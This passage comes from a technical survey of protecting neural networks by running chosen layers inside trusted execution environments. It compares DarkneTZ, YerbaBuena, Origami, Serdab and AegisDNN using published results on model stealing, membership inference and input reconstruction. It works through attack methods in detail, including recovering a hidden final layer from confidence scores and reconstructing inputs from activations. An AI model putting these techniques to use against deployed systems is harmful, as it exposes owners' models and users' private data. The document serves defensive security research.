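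### Four properties of a layer

These experiments are easy to mix up because all of them seem to show which layers "matter". Four properties need to be kept apart:

- **Importance to accuracy** is how far test accuracy falls when the layer's weights are wiped or replaced with random numbers, and the rest stay the same.
- **Change by fine-tuning** is the distance between the layer's weights in the victim and in the public model. To compare layers of different sizes, one can take the root mean square of the change per weight.
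- **Difficulty of relearning** is how far the surrogate still falls short of the victim when the attacker has every other layer, starts with the public version of this one and trains on a fixed number of labels.
- **Exposure of training records** is how much more accurate membership inference becomes when the attacker gets this layer in addition to the others.

An invented example shows how they come apart. A company has 1,000 spare parts, numbered 000 to 999, half of them in its East warehouse and half in its West warehouse, in no particular pattern. It fine-tunes a public digit reader to look at a photograph of a part number and name the warehouse. For simplicity, each of the network's five components does one job:

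1. The reader turns the photograph into a number. Fine-tuning has not changed it.
2. A brightness weight has gone from 1 to 10, but the later components ignore brightness.
3. The warehouse list has one weight per part number. Each has moved from 0 to +0.1 for East or −0.1 for West, and only the sign counts.
4. An output weight has gone from +1 to −1, because the company's software expects the two answers in the opposite order.
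5. A correction weight has gone from 0 to 1. It fixes the answer for one smudged training photograph and affects no other image.

The attacker lacks one component at a time and has labels for 50 different part numbers. The test photographs are new and clear, and each part number appears equally often. All 1,000 part numbers also appeared in training, so the list of numbers does not reveal which photographs the company used.

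| Component | Test accuracy if wiped | Change per weight | Attacker's accuracy after 50 labels | Exposes a training photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 50% | 0 | 100% | No |
| Brightness weight | 100% | 9 | 100% | No |
| Warehouse list | 50% | 0.1 | 52.5% | No |
| Output weight | 50% | 2 | 100% | No |
| Correction weight | 100% | 1 | 100% | Yes |

With the warehouse list hidden, the attacker knows 50 answers and guesses the other 950, getting half of them right, for an accuracy of (50 + 475) / 1,000 = 52.5%. This list is the component to hide from a thief, although its weights moved less than those of any other component that changed. The brightness weight moved most but is worthless. The reader is essential, but the attacker can download it. The output weight is essential and private, and using the public value would make every answer wrong, but the attacker can correct it with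 a single label. To protect the training photograph, the company has to hide the correction weight, which has no effect on the test.

In real networks, one late convolution can combine all five jobs, and its weights usually follow patterns, so an attacker needs far fewer labels than there are weights. The first two properties can also occur together. Zhang, Bengio and Singer compared the effect of resetting each layer with how far it had moved during training from scratch. They found no clear relation in the small digit network. In VGG16, the critical layers had moved further on average, but the largest change to any single weight was a poor predictor of which layers were critical. In ResNet-50, the relation was weak at best. Measuring how far fine-tuning moved a layer takes little compute for an owner who has both models, but it can't replace a test of what an attacker could recover.

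An owner worried about theft should care mainly about how hard a layer is to relearn. The same layer can be easier or harder to relearn depending on the public model and the number of labels the attacker has. With 1,000 well-chosen labels, the attacker in the example would recover the whole warehouse list. TensorShield's measure of importance, its criticality score, also has to be judged by how well it predicts what an attacker can recover.

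Exposure of training records depends on what remains outside the TEE. If the company's network had a second copy of the correction weight in an exposed layer, hiding the first would protect nothing. The retraining experiments by Maini and colleagues suggest that real networks often have such redundancy. Putting a single layer in the TEE may therefore add little protection, even if that layer reveals many records when examined alone.

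## Shielding the last layers

DarkneTZ is the best-known design that shields the last layers. Mo and colleagues built it to hide which records an owner used in training. They reported in 2020 that keeping only the final layer in a TEE made membership inference no better than guessing, with a slowdown of about 3%. Later researchers tested the same shield against an attacker who had a replacement for the missing layer, and found that it protected the training records somewhat but the model very little.

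### How DarkneTZ runs a model

DarkneTZ consists of two programs. An ordinary application in the normal world runs layers 1 to l of a network with L layers, and a trusted application in TrustZone runs layers l + 1 to L. The owner chooses where to make the cut. Inference then takes five steps:

1. The ordinary application loads the exposed layers into normal memory. It passes the remaining layers, which the owner has encrypted, to the trusted application. The trusted application decrypts them with a key stored in the TEE and keeps them in secure memory.
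2. The ordinary application takes the input image and computes the activations a₁ to aₗ.
3. It places aₗ in a buffer that both worlds can read and calls the trusted application.
4. The trusted application copies aₗ into secure memory and computes aₗ₊₁ to a_L.
5. It normalises the final output, removes whatever the owner does not want to reveal, and returns the rest through the shared buffer.

An attacker in the normal world can read every activation up to aₗ, as well as the answer. If the TEE holds only the last layer, the attacker lacks that layer's weights, the raw class scores and the loss. Hiding the loss affects the whole network, because the backward pass starts there. Without the final layer, the attacker can't calculate exact gradients for any of the exposed layers. (DarkneTZ can also fine-tune a model on the device, and in that case gradients do pass back into the normal world.)

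Running only the last layer in TrustZone raised processor time and power consumption by about 3% during inference on two small networks. On six larger ImageNet classifiers, of 4 to 159 MB, the increases were under 2%. Putting as many layers as would fit into the secure memory raised the processor time for a single inference up to tenfold. Mo and colleagues attribute most of this increase to starting the trusted application and loading its libraries, steps that later inferences don't need. Even one layer can take up most of the secure memory. On a board with 5 MiB, a final layer for 1,000 classes used 4 MiB.

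### Why the designers chose the output end

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) provided the main evidence for shielding the output end by measuring membership leakage layer by layer. The attacker has the complete model, runs a record through it, and collects the activations, the output, the loss and the gradients. Training pushes the gradients on training records towards zero, so they tend to be smaller than the gradients on other records. A separate small network processes each kind of information, and another network combines the results into one membership score. Nasr and colleagues trained the attack on 25,000 records known to be in the training set, half of the total, and 5,000 known not to be.

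The table shows the accuracy of the membership guesses for single layers of an AlexNet that classified 99% of its CIFAR-100 training images correctly but only 44% of its test images.

| Layer the attacker uses | Activations | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Second to last | 74.1% | 74.6% |
| Third to last | 72.9% | 73.5% |
| Fourth to last | not reported | 72.6% |

The last layer leaks the most, as DarkneTZ assumed, but the second-to-last layer leaks almost as much. Combining the last three layers' activations gave an attack accuracy of 74.6%, the same as the last layer alone, so the layers seem to carry largely the same information. An attacker who loses the last layer but can still read the activations before it should therefore lose only about half a percentage point. Gradients are harder to get, because calculating them for an earlier layer requires the last layer.

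The 2019 measurements by Mo and colleagues do not clearly support shielding the final layer either. Exposure peaked in the last convolutional layer, and the fully connected layer at the end had much lower exposure per neuron.

### The 2020 experiment

Mo and colleagues tested DarkneTZ against the attack of Nasr and colleagues. The target models were AlexNet, VGG-7 and a 110-layer ResNet, trained on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The attacker knew half of the training images and had to decide whether other images were also in the training set. The table reports precision, which is the share of images labelled by the attacker as training images that were in the training set. The test used equal numbers of training and other images, so random guessing gives 50%.

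| Dataset | Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision, no shield | Attack precision, last layer shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 97.0% | 43.9% | 84.7% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-7 | 83.8% | 62.7% | 71.5% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 99.6% | 72.4% | 88.3% | 50.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | AlexNet | 40.3% | 31.5% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-7 | 57.1% | 48.6% | 54.2% | 50.8% |
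| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-110 | 62.1% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 50.2% |

The Tiny ImageNet models overfitted much less, and the attack barely worked on them even without a shield. The case for DarkneTZ therefore depends on the CIFAR-100 results, where hiding one layer cut the attack's precision from as high as 88.3% to about 51%. Shielding layers from the front of the network instead did not significantly change precision until the shield reached the end.

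These results are surprisingly good given the earlier findings. With the last layer hidden, the attacker at inference could still see the activations of every earlier layer. Nasr and colleagues had reached 74.1% using only the second-to-last layer's activations, also on an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100. The two studies used different versions of AlexNet and different measures (precision and accuracy), but neither difference obviously explains a fall to 51.1%.

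In another test, the team let the attacker see everything except the output, and had the TEE return the confidence scores of the top class, the top five classes or all classes. Precision fell to about 50% in all three cases. Yet in the earlier study, the scores for all classes were enough for 74.6% accuracy. In their discussion, Mo and colleagues describe the top-five and all-class options as returning the classes' ranks, which would reveal less than their scores.

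### A replacement for the final layer

Zhang and colleagues tested the same shield, with only the final layer in the TEE, against the surrogate attack in their benchmark. Averaged over the twelve cases, the surrogate was 3.92 times as accurate as against a fully shielded model, compared with 4.28 times with no shield. For membership inference, the ratio was 1.28× with the last layer shielded and 1.39× with no shield. When Li and colleagues added two more networks, the surrogate accuracy ratio rose to 4.27× and the membership inference ratio stayed at 1.28×.

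For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the results were:

| Attack | No shield | Last layer shielded | Fully shielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing: surrogate's test accuracy | 81.63% | 70.11% | 15.41% |
| Membership inference: accuracy | 82.75% | 81.10% | 50.00% |

The final layer of this network is easy to replace. It has 512 × 100 = 51,200 weights and 100 biases, under half a percent of the network's parameters. The victim's exposed layers already do the harder task of turning each photograph into 512 numbers so that images of the same class end up close together. The attacker only needs to learn which region of this 512-dimensional space belongs to which class, and the victim's answers to fewer than 500 queries were enough to classify 70.11% of the test images correctly.

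The replacement also gives the attacker a complete model to use for membership inference. In 2020, Mo and colleagues' attacker could read the exposed layers but had nothing to put in place of the hidden one. Zhang and colleagues' attacker runs each record through a complete surrogate and reads its confidence scores. If the exposed layers produce unusually clear activations for training records, the new final layer will turn them into unusually high confidence, even though the attacker trained that layer on a few hundred other images.

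This difference probably explains much of the conflict between the two results, but not all of it. Yang, Ramshankar and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Deep Neural Networks on Edge from Membership Inference Attacks*, tested DarkneTZ with a gradient-based attack that did not train a surrogate on the victim model's outputs. On CIFAR-100, the attack was still 65.1% accurate against AlexNet, 72.4% against VGG-16 and 60.6% against ResNet-20. Their attacker had a different advantage over the one in 2020: they assumed it could get gradients for the exposed layers from normal memory, although ordinary inference does not compute gradients. Even so, two teams with different attacks have found that membership inference is still well above chance accuracy when the final layer is hidden.

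### Why the protection varies between networks

Sun and colleagues observed that shielding the final classifier is often enough to stop membership inference on simple models but not on complex ones. On STL-10, TensorShield's advantage over designs that shield only the first or last layers grew with model complexity, which they ranked from MobileNetV2 through ResNet18 and ResNet50 to VGG16. Their explanation is that in complex models the layers before the classifier also hold a lot of membership information.

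The twenty cases reported by Li and colleagues show a similar pattern. The table averages their results for each network over the four datasets. The last column compares how far above 50% the attack stays with and without the shield.

| Network | Membership accuracy, no shield | Last layer shielded | Share of the attacker's advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.4% | 58.8% | 52% |
| ResNet18 | 73.0% | 67.1% | 26% |
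| ResNet34 | 66.7% | 62.4% | 26% |
| VGG16 | 67.3% | 65.9% | 8% |
| VGG19 | 67.3% | 65.6% | 10% |

Shielding the last layer removed about half of the attacker's advantage on AlexNet, a quarter on the ResNets and a tenth or less on the VGGs. The small VGG reductions may be mostly noise, because in three of the twenty cases the attack did slightly better with the shield than without it. Depth alone does not explain the pattern, since ResNet34 has nearly twice as many layers as ResNet18 but benefited equally.

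Even for AlexNet, where the shield worked best, the average was not close to 50%. The ranking of networks also changes with the dataset. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DarkneTZ removed 70% of the attacker's advantage on ResNet-20 and 20% on VGG-16 with CIFAR-100, but 27% and 51% with Tiny ImageNet. An owner therefore can't tell from the type of network alone whether hiding the classifier will be enough, and would have to run the attack on the actual model.

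### Splitting late layers so that more of them fit

If the layers before the classifier also leak, the obvious remedy is to shield more of them. Late convolutions quickly fill the secure memory, but Yang and colleagues avoid this by computing a convolution in pieces, which they call depth-wise partitioning.

A convolution makes each channel of its output by adding up contributions from all the input channels:

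Oₙ = Kₙ₁ ∗ I₁ + Kₙ₂ ∗ I₂ + … + Kₙ_M ∗ I_M

Here Iₘ is the m-th of M input channels, Kₙₘ is the part of the n-th filter that applies to it, and ∗ is the sliding multiplication. Each term needs only one input channel and one small grid of weights, so the trusted application can load the data for as many terms as fit in memory, compute and add those terms, and load the next batch. It finishes one output channel before starting the next.

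Computing one output channel at a time saves a lot of memory for the late ResNet18 convolution with 512 input channels and 512 filters of 3×3. Running the whole layer at once takes about 9.2 MiB for the weights, inputs and outputs. One filter has 512 × 9 = 4,608 weights, or 18 KiB, so computing one channel from the complete 98 KiB input takes less than 120 KiB. But the amount of arithmetic stays the same, and all of it runs on the processor inside the TEE.

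A designer also has to keep the partial results inside the trusted execution environment, because an attacker who sees a convolution's complete input and output can solve for its weights even if the convolution is computed in pieces.

Yang and colleagues shielded the last three layers of each network on a Raspberry Pi 3B+. They also converted the weights and activations from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, which cut the memory needed by about three quarters. The table gives the accuracy of their gradient-based membership attack.

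| Network | Dataset | No shield | DarkneTZ | Last three layers, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CIFAR-100 | 88.0% | 65.1% | 59.2% |
| AlexNet | Tiny ImageNet | 94.1% | 70.7% | 59.1% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 77.9% | 72.4% | 66.9% |
| VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet | 75.5% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 85.0% | 60.6% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-20 | Tiny ImageNet | 65.1% | 61.0% | 57.0% |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 28.8 percentage points for AlexNet, 11.0 for VGG-16 and 35.3 for ResNet-20. DarkneTZ had already achieved most of that drop for AlexNet and ResNet-20, and half of it for VGG-16. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing only for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues stopped at three layers because hiding more did not weaken this attack further.

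The extra layers may not account for all of the improvement over DarkneTZ, because the system also changed the number format and tried to hide the architecture. The attempt to hide the architecture looks weak, because the TEE decrypts the file describing it and puts it in memory that the normal world can read, where an attacker who controls the operating system could find it. The team also did not test an attacker who rebuilds the three missing layers from a public model and queries, so the figures are not comparable with the benchmark's.

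Splitting was much slower than shielding one small layer. The time per image rose from 4.65 to 13.06 seconds for AlexNet, from 4.65 to 11.41 for VGG-16 and from 4.19 to 5.30 for ResNet-20, whose last layers are small. With 8-bit numbers, the protected versions took 6.62, 5.80 and 2.27 seconds.

#### When the app returns its confidence scores

Yang and colleagues assumed that the app returns its confidence scores, so an attacker can see them whichever layers are shielded. They trained a second attack on the scores alone. When the attacker's stand-in network had the same architecture as the victim, this attack was 87.7% accurate against AlexNet, 87.4% against VGG-16 and 94.4% against ResNet-20.

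They made the scores less revealing by changing how the last layer's weights were converted to 8-bit numbers. The conversion requires a scale, and they searched for one that kept the output close to the original while making a simulated membership attack as inaccurate as possible. The attack's accuracy fell to 69.9% for AlexNet, 84.5% for VGG-16 and 88.9% for ResNet-20, while each model's own accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less. Returning only the label would withhold the scores this attack needs.

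### What is left for a thief

Shielding the last layer does little to prevent model stealing, which Mo and colleagues did not test. Over the twenty cases, it lowered the surrogate's accuracy by an average of 9.9 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 on STL-10, compared with no shield. The surrogate of VGG16 on STL-10 scored 90.03% with nothing hidden, 89.17% with the last layer hidden and 18.97% with everything hidden.

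If the TEE returns confidence scores for all classes, the attacker may not need to train anything. A classifier normally turns its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to one. For two classes i and j, the probabilities then satisfy

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · a + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

where a is the activation entering the final layer and wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and bias for class i. The attacker can read a in the normal world, so each image gives one linear equation. In ResNet18, there are 512 unknown differences between the weights and one between the biases, and 513 different images should generally be enough to find them. The same images serve for every pair of classes. The solution leaves out anything that all classes have in common, but that has no effect on the probabilities. DarkneTZ's option of returning all the scores,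 if they are precise enough, would therefore give away the layer that the TEE is hiding.

Limiting queries would not solve the problem either, because the labels an attacker needs to train a new final layer don't have to come from the victim. Someone with a few photographs of each class can label them by hand and run them through the stolen layers. The attack also depends less on a public model than it does when other layers are missing, since the attacker usually has to train a new final layer anyway. A company that trains its own architecture from scratch would probably be almost as exposed as one that builds on a public model if it hid only the final layer.

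One way to avoid this is to expose only layers that contain nothing private. *eNNclave* (Schlögl and Böhme, 2020) keeps the confidential weights in the last layers and uses public ones for the rest. It reports accuracy close to that of a model whose layers are all private. However, when Zhang and colleagues put only the last layer in the TEE and a public network outside it, accuracy fell by an average of 34%. The number of private layers may explain part of the difference, since Li and colleagues' survey describes eNNclave as using several. In general, it is difficult for a few late layers to learn the whole task from features that someone else trained for another purpose. MirrorNet, a 2023 design in the same survey, exposes a low-accuracy network and corrects its output inside the TEE, but Li and colleagues note that the exposed network still leaks some private information.

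Shielding more layers, working back from the output towards the input, also makes the model harder to steal, but preventing theft requires a far larger shield than preventing membership inference. Shielding only the final layer adds little overhead, withholds confidence scores and exact gradients, and makes membership inference less accurate on some networks, but it leaves nearly all of the trained model open to theft.

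## Shielding the first layers

Designers who shield the first layers usually want to hide a user's photograph from the cloud server that classifies it. The photograph enters the network as pixels, and each layer makes it look less like a picture. If an enclave runs the network until the activation no longer reveals the photograph, the server's GPU can run the remaining layers outside the enclave. It is hard to know when the network has reached that point, and YerbaBuena, Origami and Serdab each propose a different test.

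### A three-part split

YerbaBuena (Gu et al.) divides a classifier into three parts. The first layers run in an SGX enclave, and the remaining layers run unencrypted outside it. The last part, a lookup that turns class numbers into class names, also runs inside the enclave. The names need protection because a name such as "limousine" reveals much of what the photograph shows.

The owner splits the model on their own computer, encrypts the first layers and the list of class names, and uploads them with the unencrypted remaining layers. The owner checks remotely that the enclave is running the expected code before sending it the keys. Users then send encrypted photographs. The enclave decrypts each one, runs the first layers and passes the activation to the exposed layers, which compute a probability for each class number. The enclave then looks up the names of the most likely classes and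 returns them encrypted.

The encryption also authenticates the sender, so the enclave rejects any image from someone without a valid key. This stops the server's operator from feeding in other images and recording their activations. Gu and colleagues considered two ways of reconstructing an image from its activation. One searches for an image that produces the same activation, which requires the weights of the first layers. The other trains a network on pairs of images and activations, which requires queries. Without running either attack, they argue that neither can start, because the enclave hides the weights and blocks the queries.

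### Choosing the cut by what another network recognises

An attacker may not need to reconstruct the input photograph from an early convolution's activations, because each channel, displayed as a small grey image, often shows the outlines of the scene. Gu and colleagues test for this with a second network, which they call an oracle. If a channel still shows the subject, the oracle should classify it much as it classifies the original photograph.

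Let p be the oracle's class probabilities for the photograph, and qᵢⱼ its probabilities for channel j of layer i. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

It is zero when the two agree on every class k, and it grows as they disagree. The most revealing channel in a layer is the one with the smallest divergence. The rule compares that channel with u, a uniform guess that gives every class the same probability, as someone would who had seen nothing:

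δᵢ = minⱼ D(p ‖ qᵢⱼ) / D(p ‖ u)

A ratio below 1 means that at least one channel gives the oracle more information than a blind guess would. The owner may cut after layer i only if the ratio is above 1 at that layer and at every later one.

The last condition matters in practice. In the Darknet Reference Model, a small classifier, the uniform guess had a divergence of 3.00 and layer 1's most revealing channel had 3.08. Layer 1 would have passed on its own, but the team put the cut at layer 4.

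| Network | Layers in total | Cut after layer | Share of computation in the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet Reference Model | 17 | 4 | 20.88% |
| Extraction Model | 28 | 3 | 10.9% |
| DenseNet | 306 | 21 | 30.3% |

DenseNet needs a later cut because each layer within its four dense blocks receives the outputs of all earlier layers in the block, rather than only the previous one. In this implementation, a "route" layer after every two convolutions collects these outputs. The most revealing channel of layer 4, a convolution, had a divergence of 5.24, a ratio of about 1.75. At layer 5, a route layer, this fell to 2.27, a ratio of about 0.76, because the route layer reintroduced the clearer early activations. An enclave that stopped at layer 4 would have to expose those activations, since the next layers need them. No such connections run between blocks, so the first safe cut by this rule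 is at layer 21, the end of the first block.

The rule has several weaknesses as a test of secrecy. The oracle was trained to classify photographs and may misclassify an outline that a person would easily recognise. A ratio above 1 can therefore mean only that the oracle has misclassified the image with high confidence. The rule also tests each channel separately, whereas an attacker can combine all of them.

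The threshold also varies between photographs because the denominator equals log N minus the entropy of p, where N is the number of classes and the entropy measures the oracle's uncertainty. With 1,000 classes and natural logarithms, the denominator is about 6.9 when the oracle is certain and close to zero when it assigns the classes nearly equal probabilities. The threshold is therefore low for photographs that the oracle classifies with little certainty, and an owner would have to check many images before trusting a cut.

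### Origami's trained attacker

Narra, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments*, tested possible cuts by trying to reconstruct the photographs. Their system, Origami, also speeds up the protected layers. The enclave adds secret random numbers to the data, the GPU computes the convolution on the disguised data, and the enclave removes the effect of the random numbers and applies the non-linear step. This method comes from Slalom, an earlier system that uses it for the whole network. Origami uses it only up to the cut and runs the remaining layers on the GPU without disguising the data.

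The attack uses a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator receives an activation and generates an image to match it. The discriminator receives an image together with the activation and classifies the image as real or generated. Narra and colleagues assumed that the attacker could send unlimited images to the service and so collect as many training pairs as needed. They trained a separate GAN for each cut they tested in VGG-16, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Training the GAN for the second layer took nearly seven days.

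They scored the results by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 0 for images with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. The attacker reconstructed recognisable images from layers 1 and 2. Reconstruction failed at layer 3, a pooling layer, which shrinks each channel by keeping only the largest number in each small square, but succeeded again at layer 4. It failed at layers 6 and 7, and SSIM stayed below 0.2 for all later layers. Because reconstruction can succeed again after failing at one layer, the team accepts a cut only if it also fails at the next two layers. They cut VGG-16 after layer 6, which shields four convolutional layers and two pooling layers. The other nine convolutional layers and all three fully connected layers run outside the trusted execution environment.

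With this cut, VGG-16 ran 12.7 times as fast as it did entirely inside SGX, compared with about 10 times for Slalom. It was still about eight times slower than an unprotected network on the GPU.

The recovery at layer 4 is a problem for the whole method. Layer 4 is computed from layer 3, so it can't hold anything about the photograph that layer 3 lacks. This contradicts Narra and colleagues' suggestion that pooling loses spatial relationships and the next convolutions restore them. An attacker given the activation from layer 3 could run it through layer 4, which is exposed, and reconstruct the photograph from the result. The failure at layer 3 therefore came from one attacker's training, and the failures from layer 6 onwards may have too. The activation leaving layer 6 has 56 × 56 × 128 = 401,408 numbers, more than twice the 150,528 in the original photograph, so it has plenty of room for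 the missing detail.

Origami's test is more demanding than the KL rule because it lets the attacker learn from all the channels together. Passing either test shows the owner only that the activation resisted one particular method of extracting information about the input.

### Reconstructions from deeper layers

Most later attacks come from research on split inference, in which a phone runs the first layers and sends the activation to a server. The server has access to the same information as a GPU outside an enclave. An attack's relevance to an enclave depends on whether the attacker also needs the weights of the shielded layers or the ability to query them.

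#### Attacks that need the weights

Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, search for an image x′ whose activation matches the observed one, h*:

x′ = arg minₓ d(f(x), h*) + λR(x)

Here f is the hidden part of the network, d measures the distance between activations, R penalises images that don't look natural, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, replaces a simple penalty and keeps the search among realistic pictures.

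They attacked CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used image encoders, with ten photographs from each of three collections. Reconstructions from the last of CLIP's twelve transformer layers scored 0.67 on a multi-scale version of SSIM, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method they tested. For DINOv2 the scores were 0.76 and 0.45. An enclave that ran the whole encoder and released only its output would not have hidden these photographs from an attacker who knew the weights.

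An enclave normally hides those weights, but Lei and colleagues justify their assumption by noting that many products use a public encoder unchanged. In that case, the attacker can download the shielded layers, and the enclave keeps only the photograph secret.

If the owner has fine-tuned the shielded layers, the attacker has only an approximation of them. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* by recovering prompts from the middle layer of the language model Llama-3. They scored the overlap between the recovered and original word pieces out of 100. On a set of mental-health questions, the score was about 91 when the attack used the exact weights. It was 32 when the model had been fine-tuned for medicine and the attack used only the public weights. Training the public model to match the fine-tuned model's activations, which requires querying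 the fine-tuned model, raised the score to 43.

Fine-tuning therefore gives some protection. It may give less in an image classifier with only three or four hidden layers, since differences from the public model have fewer layers in which to build up. That would need testing on the specific model.

Public first layers would also make the class names in YerbaBuena easier to discover. The attacker could run a few labelled photographs through the public layers and then the exposed ones, and note which class number scored highest for each kind of object.

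#### Attacks that need only queries

An attacker without the weights can train an inverse network on example images and their activations to reconstruct images from activations. In *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared this method with their own attack, which uses the weights and a face generator. Both attacks targeted a ResNet-18 trained on 64×64-pixel photographs of faces. The table gives the SSIM of the reconstructions.

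| Position of the cut | Attacker knows the weights | Inverse network, queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | 0.945 | 0.764 |
| Middle | 0.857 | 0.694 |
| Deepest | 0.697 | 0.642 |

Knowing the weights helped the attacker a great deal at the shallowest cut but only a little at the deepest. The attack that used the weights also benefited from a face generator that the team had trained on other pictures from the same collection. With a generator trained on a different collection, the attack's score at the deepest cut fell to 0.537.

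Lei and colleagues also trained an inverse network for CLIP. Its reconstructions from the last layer scored 0.74 on multi-scale SSIM, higher than those from their main attack, but were less faithful by a measure closer to human perception. Origami's designers assumed this type of attacker, with unlimited training pairs, but trained theirs on 50,000 images. The CLIP network had about 640,000, half of ImageNet's training set. CLIP's vision transformer may also preserve more spatial detail than the VGG-16 model attacked in Origami's case. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat Origami's cut as safe against a better-resourced attacker.

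YerbaBuena blocks these attacks as long as the server's operator can't get a valid key. But if the service is open to the public, the operator could register as a customer, send in thousands of photographs and record the activation for each.

#### Attacks that need neither

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) describes an attack that works without the hidden layers' weights and without querying those layers. The attacker builds a substitute for them and trains it until its activations resemble the real ones. The attacker can query the substitute freely, and uses the resulting pairs of inputs and activations to train an inverse network that also works on the real activations. According to the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), the attacker does not need to know the architecture of the hidden layers either.

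Shielding the first layers in an enclave withholds nothing this attacker needs, because the enclave must send the activations to the GPU. But the attack was demonstrated in split learning, where a server and its clients train a model together. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) notes that the attack exploits features the client sends during training. A server that only runs a finished model would have to rely on the activations from ordinary use.

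The attacker also needs some idea of what the photographs look like. According to the survey, attackers who only observe typically need access to the model, a similar set of images or a good image generator. Someone running a face-recognition server could probably find enough photographs of faces. Attackers can also reconstruct inputs from gradients, but only during training.

### Serdab and the twenty-pixel rule

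The third and simplest test comes from *Serdab* (Elgamal and Nahrstedt, 2020), which is designed to hide home security footage from the company whose servers analyse it. The company might otherwise keep the footage for purposes such as advertising. *Serdab* runs layers outside the enclave once each channel of the activation has shrunk to about 20×20 pixels or less.

The threshold comes from a study in which ten people tried to name the object in images of activations from five networks. They were always right when the images were larger than 110×110 pixels and nearly always right at 26×26 to 32×32, but accuracy dropped sharply at 12×12 to 18×18. The study measured what people can recognise by eye, but a program can use far more of the activation. For a 224×224 photograph, each channel in ResNet18's third stage is only 14×14 pixels, but the 256 channels together contain 50,176 numbers.

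Following the rule can also be slow. In GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet, the channels became small enough only after 80% of the running time, compared with less than 50% in AlexNet and ResNet. Elgamal and Nahrstedt therefore split the work between two enclaves on different machines. The activation travels between them encrypted, so the split can come anywhere in the network, and the first enclave starts on the next video frame while the second finishes the previous one. With two enclaves and a GPU, the system processed video 3.2 to 4.7 times as fast as a single enclave.

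### What the first layers hide from a thief

Zhang and colleagues tested whether shielding the first layers also keeps a model from being copied, which these designs were not meant to do. They put Serdab's first four layers in the TEE and gave the attacker everything else. The attacker's surrogate was on average 4.03 times as accurate as one made from a fully shielded model, compared with 4.28 times with no shield. For membership inference, the ratios were 1.34 and 1.39. On both measures, shielding the first four layers was less effective than shielding only the last one.

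Serdab gives four layers as an example for GoogLeNet, but its rule would often shield more. With 224×224 photographs, ResNet18's channels do not shrink below 20×20 until the tenth weighted layer. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of shielding only the first few layers, but it understates how much Serdab would hide in some networks.

The average conceals large differences between networks. The table averages the published results for each network over the four datasets.

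| Network | Surrogate accuracy, no shield | First four layers shielded | Fully shielded | Membership accuracy, no shield | First four layers shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 76.7% | 65.5% | 24.7% | 68.4% | 63.0% |
| ResNet18 | 88.9% | 85.4% | 25.6% | 73.0% | 70.7% |
| VGG16 | 86.8% | 85.6% | 22.5% | 67.3% | 67.1% |

Shielding four layers helped AlexNet most, probably because they are half of its eight weighted layers. For VGG16, the shield made almost no difference to either attack.

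The attack works so well because the first layers of most image classifiers detect edges, corners and patches of colour, which are useful for nearly any photograph. An owner who starts with a public model therefore has little reason to change its first layers much. The public layers then fit well in front of the stolen ones, as the transfer experiments by Yosinski and colleagues would suggest.

Shielding the first layers also slows the network considerably while protecting few of its weights. ResNet18's first four convolutions have 9,408 + 3 × 36,864 = 120,000 weights, about 1% of the network, but they do about a quarter of the arithmetic on 224×224 images. If the TEE is 30 times slower than the GPU, moving these layers inside it would make the network take more than eight times as long to run (0.74 + 0.26 × 30 ≈ 8.5).

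Someone who holds the device may be able to recover the hidden weights from recorded inputs and outputs, even without a public model. If the TEE holds only ResNet18's first convolution and its ReLU step, the attacker has to find 147 weights and a bias for each filter. A single 224×224 photograph produces 112 × 112 = 12,544 outputs per filter, and every output above zero gives an exact linear equation, so one varied photograph should generally be enough to solve for the whole layer. A phone app has to accept the attacker's photographs because the attacker is usually the user, whereas a cloud enclave can refuse them because the attacker and the user are different people.

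Hiding the input achieves little on a phone. It might protect a user's photo from some malicious software, but software that controls the operating system can usually copy the photo before it reaches the TEE.

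## Shielding intermediate layers

AegisDNN and SOTER can both shield layers anywhere in a network. AegisDNN is designed for correct answers rather than secrecy, so it shields the layers that would do the most damage if corrupted. SOTER shields randomly chosen layers and disguises the rest to keep the owner's weights secret.

### AegisDNN's search for fragile layers

Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *AegisDNN*, consider an attacker who flips bits in the memory of a self-driving car or a robot. A few flipped bits can change a classifier's answer without causing a crash that anyone would notice. AegisDNN runs the most fragile layers in an SGX enclave, where the attacker can't alter them, and the others on the GPU. It selects them in four steps:

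1. It runs each layer on the GPU and in the enclave, and records the longest time each takes.
2. It injects faults into one layer's weights or input, leaves the other layers intact, and counts how often the top label changes.
3. It estimates the same probability for combinations of layers. A network with N layers has 2^N possible shields, so the system tests a random sample and fits a linear regression to predict the rest. For AlexNet the sample took 72 hours, whereas testing every combination would have taken an estimated 33 years.
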